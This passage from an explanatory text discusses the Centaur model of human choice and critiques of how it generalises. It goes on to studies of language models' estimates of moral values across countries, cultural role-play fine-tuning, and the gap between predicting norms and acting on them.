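where L₁ and L₂ are two thin tables that training adjusts, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. In Centaur the thin tables are only 8 numbers wide, so L₁ and L₂ together would hold 128,000, or 0.2% as many. Across the whole model, the new numbers came to 0.15% of the original ones, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

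The training counted only the tokens that recorded a participant's response. Centaur therefore got no credit for predicting the instructions or the outcomes.

### Four tests on unfamiliar material

Binz and colleagues measured the average *negative log-likelihood*, another name for the logarithmic loss used for cloning drivers, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64%, since exp(−0.44) ≈ 0.64. They compared Centaur with plain Llama and with *cognitive models*, which are formulas that psychologists have developed for particular kinds of task:

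| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New participants in familiar experiments** | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| **Familiar task with a new cover story** | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| **Slot machines with a third option** | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| **Logical reasoning** | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tasks offer different numbers of choices.

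For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. This tests transfer to new people but hardly to a new group, since the held-out participants came from the same studies. Fine-tuning improved the predictions in every experiment, and Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. The comparison puts the cognitive models at some disadvantage, because each used a single set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately. Centaur could adjust to each person using the earlier part of that person's transcript.

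The second test used a well-known two-stage gambling task. In the Psych-101 version, participants fly spaceships to planets in search of treasure, while in the new version they ride magic carpets. The choices and odds work in much the same way, so this is close to transfer to a new layout. The change doesn't affect a formula for the task, which never uses the words, but a language model would fail if it had merely tied its predictions to spaceships.

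A task called Maggie's farm changes the structure of the problem by adding a third slot machine. Psych-101 had experiments with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model did barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. Its parameters had been fitted to a two-machine task, so its poor score reflects that formula more than how hard the new task was for Centaur.

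Logical reasoning is the clearest case of transfer to a new task. Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logical reasoning problems out of the training data, and fine-tuning on other kinds of choice still helped. They couldn't compare the result with a cognitive model, because no experiment in the training data was similar enough to fit one.

They also tried six more unfamiliar experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, where the best choice can depend on what another player does. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did in all six, though the difference in one, a long sequential decision task, was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). A smaller version built on Llama 3.1 8B did well on tasks close to its training data but transferred less reliably.

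None of these tests involved a new convention. The participants also came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge. Accurate predictions for a new person in this sample are therefore weak evidence that the model would accurately predict people elsewhere.

### How much the earlier choices give away

Many people tend to repeat their previous choice. If a participant presses the same button as last time in 80% of trials, a model using only that rate would score 0.50 on average, well below the 0.69 for a coin flip (lower is better). It would need no information about what the buttons do.

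In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. They separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models without the task description, but on other tasks it did worse than those models without the earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues' own results suggest the same thing. For two experiments, they estimated a *noise ceiling*, the best score any model should be able to reach given how inconsistent people are. Centaur substantially exceeded it. They explain that the usual way of estimating the ceiling ignores patterns across a session, and Centaur can use those patterns. When Centaur predicted each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models, at about half the estimated ceiling.

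Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the instructions on the four tasks where Centaur had done best:

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| **Original transcript** | 4 of 4 |
| **Transcript without the instructions** | 4 of 4 |
| **Transcript with an instruction always to answer J** | 4 of 4 |
| **Nothing but the earlier choices** | 2 of 4 |

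Centaur would have predicted human choices very badly if it had followed the instruction to answer J. Its predictions were better than that, and Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. They also report that it did significantly better with the original transcript than with any of the altered ones, so the context made some difference.

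The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, and the transcript showed a participant who was plainly ignoring the instruction. A person predicting that participant's next choice wouldn't pick J every time either. Removing the instructions also left much of the information in place. In a task about planting trees, for instance, the transcript still included the points for each decision and what the opposite decision would have earned.

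In the last row, Centaur beat specialised formulas on two tasks when given only a string of earlier button presses, which is harder to explain away. Centaur may have done better partly because formulas that treat everybody alike are weak, but the result means that a good score on these tasks can't by itself show that a model has understood what the participant was trying to do. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published its article.

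Using a person's history is fair if the aim is to predict that person. A robot that has passed the same colleague forty times should use those encounters. But a robot meeting a stranger has no such record, and a newcomer to a community has no record of its own either.

### Choosing without a person to follow

For all the scores above, Centaur predicted one choice at a time, and the transcript then continued with what the person really did, so a wrong prediction was not carried forward. The comparison of pedestrian robots in Zurich worked the same way.

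In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when Centaur's own choices go into the transcript. They explain the difference this makes with a *reversal task*, in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until the odds swap without warning.

Suppose a person chooses machine 1 for 55 trials, notices the change, and chooses machine 2 for the remaining 45. A formula that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right and misses only the switch, which is the choice the experiment was about. If a formula that repeats its previous choice with probability 98/99 plays on its own, it never switches in about 37% of runs, and in the others it switches at times unrelated to the rewards.

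Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in a reversal task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, its response to the reversal was weak and varied a lot between runs. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, while Llama reversed more convincingly. The choices to be predicted came from a standard learning formula, not from people, so the prediction part of the test measures resemblance to an idealised learner. The driving network that received the car's past positions was also better at predicting than at driving.

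The evidence from a second task is mixed. In the *horizon task*, the instructions dictate the first four choices between two machines, and the participant then gets either one free choice or six. People with six choices left explore more because they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had already run Centaur on this task, with the model making its own choices. It earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices didn't differ between one free choice and six the way people's do, and that its good choices didn't increase as much as people's over the game.

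Both findings could be right, because an average over the whole task doesn't show learning. Somebody who picks the better machine 60% of the time at first and 80% later earns about as much as somebody who picks it 70% of the time throughout. The two groups still disagree about exploration, and settling that would require a shared set of measurements.

The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is the most similar to learning a social rule. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without notice. Centaur was not trained on this test. It predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did, and when it played by itself it made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. Sticking to an old rule is like continuing to drive on the right after moving to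 Singapore, where people drive on the left.

### A participant or a reader

Some of Centaur's critics object to treating it as a participant. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur is given the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and continues it, but never takes part in an experiment itself. On this view, Centaur has one task, not 160, however well it performs, so its range is no evidence of a general model of the mind. The paper accepts that such a model may keep getting better at predicting behaviour.

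Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for ways in which Centaur differed from people. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a *Science* news story reposted by the site Kritik Bakış, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, so Centaur had trained on records of people reaching the limit of their memory, but it evidently hadn't acquired a similar limit.

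The two-stage gambling task raises a subtler version of the problem. Each spaceship usually flies to one planet and occasionally to the other. Suppose a ship takes its rare route and the player finds treasure. A player who plans ahead will pick the other ship next time, because it usually goes to that planet, while a player who repeats whatever led to treasure will pick the same ship. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's simulated runs included both styles and mixtures of them, as human runs do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that making the same choices as people doesn't show that Centaur uses the same process, because it has no explicit mechanism for this planning.

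For a forecaster, this may not matter. It matters for transfer, as it did with the clearance and wall rewards in the corridor.

Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that the goal of his field was understanding, not prediction. Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, but he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for such theories.

In an example from the original paper, participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that participants counted the good ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed.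 In all of them, participants had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted mixture of the two strategies brought the formula's score to 71.7. Binz and colleagues had used a black box to find a rule that people could read, and doing the same with records of queues or greetings would also be useful.

### Moral values in 48 countries

Predicting what people do is different from predicting what they approve of. Plenty of people break speed limits that they support.

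*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can accurately describe what people in different countries consider right and wrong. The human data came from a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. PsyPost reports that 90,802 people in 48 countries took part. The models answered the same questionnaire in the role of an average citizen of each country.

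The models tended to overestimate how much people value care and underestimate how much they value purity. In an account for the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the researchers add that the models overstated the moral concerns of Western countries such as the United States and Australia and understated those of several others, including Morocco and Nigeria. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that the models did especially badly on the Middle East.

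The difference in *overall* concern might instead arise because people in some countries are more likely to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. A model could miss that habit without misjudging anyone's morals. The errors about particular values are stronger evidence of moral misjudgment, because a general tendency to agree would raise the scores for care and purity alike.

The researchers questioned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. They say it is unclear whether newer models, or models trained in languages other than English, would make the same errors. They think the large share of English and Western text in the training data is a plausible cause of the errors, but they haven't tested this.

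Other work suggests that results depend heavily on the model and the subject. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of models with international surveys, reports that the answers of many earlier or smaller models had almost no correlation with people's answers, or a negative one, while GPT-4o did much better. This is compatible with the 48-country study, because a model can rank countries fairly well and still be wrong about the average answer in each.

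*Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that the models' errors differed by kind of norm. The models were strict on anti-civic behaviour and varied little from country to country. Their answers on personal and bioethical questions clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries, while their answers on political violence became more spread out. A single correction for "Western bias" would therefore improve some answers but make others worse.

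Telling a model which country to speak for doesn't always reduce its bias. *Exploring Cultural Variations* cites an evaluation of 107 countries in which such prompts reduced bias for 71–81% of them. According to *EvalMORAAL* (2025), earlier researchers found that fine-tuning a model on survey data improved its estimates across countries but made its estimates of English-speaking moral norms worse.

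Small changes of wording can also affect the results of these tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could shift when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", although the labels have nothing to do with any culture's values. Researchers who ask each question in only one form can't tell how much of an apparent cultural difference comes from the form.

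Even a perfect score on the questionnaire would cover only part of what a newcomer needs. One item is the statement that the body should be treated as a temple. Agreeing with it expresses a personal belief, whereas a social norm in Bicchieri's sense also depends on what people expect of one another. A robot in Morocco couldn't use the correct national average for purity to decide whether to take its turn before an older customer.

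### Learning a culture from role-play

Questionnaire answers are a limited form of demonstration. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) describes an attempt to teach models cultural values through conversations instead. The idea came from research on how children learn from the people around them, which also inspired DeepMind's agent that followed a demonstrator between coloured spheres.

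The people in these conversations were simulated. GPT-4 adapted social scenes to each culture, for instance by moving a meeting from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou and changing the characters' names. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B played the characters, each with a private goal. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations, and a model labelled each turn with the speaker's intention and whether it reflected a cultural expectation, such as showing humility to someone of higher status. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models to continue the conversations and to state the speakers' intentions.

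Liu and colleagues tested the results on 44 questions about social values and norms from the World Values Survey, in five countries: China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. For each country, the model answered as 1,000 people whose age, sex and other details came from real respondents. They compared its answers with the real survey answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where a lower figure means a closer match.

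| Model | Divergence before training | Divergence after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.601 | 0.511 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.482 | 0.488 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.608 | 0.603 |

If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, a model that answers "yes" 98% of the time has a divergence of about 0.60, and one that answers "yes" between 95% and 96% of the time has a divergence of 0.51. The best improvement in the table is therefore small, and the trained Llama still fitted the survey less well than Qwen2.5 7B did without cultural training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on individual answers rose from 31.6% to 39.7%.

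Liu and colleagues checked that the social content mattered by training the same Llama model on conversations about mathematics, which lowered the divergence only to 0.582, about a fifth of the full improvement. Training on the role-played conversations alone lowered it to 0.570, and training on the intentions alone made no useful difference, but training on both lowered it to 0.511. The intentions seem to help a model only when it also learns from the conversations they explain.

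The larger doubt is about the conversations the small models learned from, in which Llama 3.1 70B role-played people in Suzhou. Liu and colleagues warn that such conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures. The role-play prompts also drew on the Inglehart–Welzel map of world cultures, which is based on World Values Survey answers, so some information about the test may have reached the models through the prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest using recordings of real conversations, which would avoid both problems, but they don't know how well that would work.

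### From knowing to doing

Suppose one person in ten pushes in at a crowded doorway, and nearly everyone disapproves. A model could be right about this in three different ways:

| Ability | What success would look like at the doorway | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting conduct** | Giving a 10% chance that the next person pushes in | Binz and colleagues' held-out data |
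| **Predicting approval** | Reporting that nearly everyone disapproves | The 48-country questionnaire and the World Values Survey |
| **Acting** | Going to the back of the queue | Neither |

Namazova and colleagues come closest to testing the last one, because they let Centaur make its own choices. But they judged it by how closely it resembled people, and a robot that perfectly resembled the people at this doorway would push in one time in ten. A robot that always took the most common action would never push in here, but it would always speed on a road where most drivers do.

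A model's answers about approval don't establish how it will behave either. Zewail and colleagues leave open whether the errors they found also appear outside questionnaires, in fields such as education and health care. Even in a simple setting, knowing the norm doesn't guarantee following it. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about one café test in ten after being told the hidden norm outright.

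Acting also requires details that may be missing from both kinds of training text. A survey can show that people in a country dislike queue-jumping, but not how much space they leave between themselves and the person ahead, or whether someone who steps out to take a phone call keeps her place. Records of behaviour could supply those details, but they would also include people pushing in. A model trained on both surveys and records would still need a way to select which recorded behaviour to copy, and researchers would have to test it in a queue to find out whether it had selected well.
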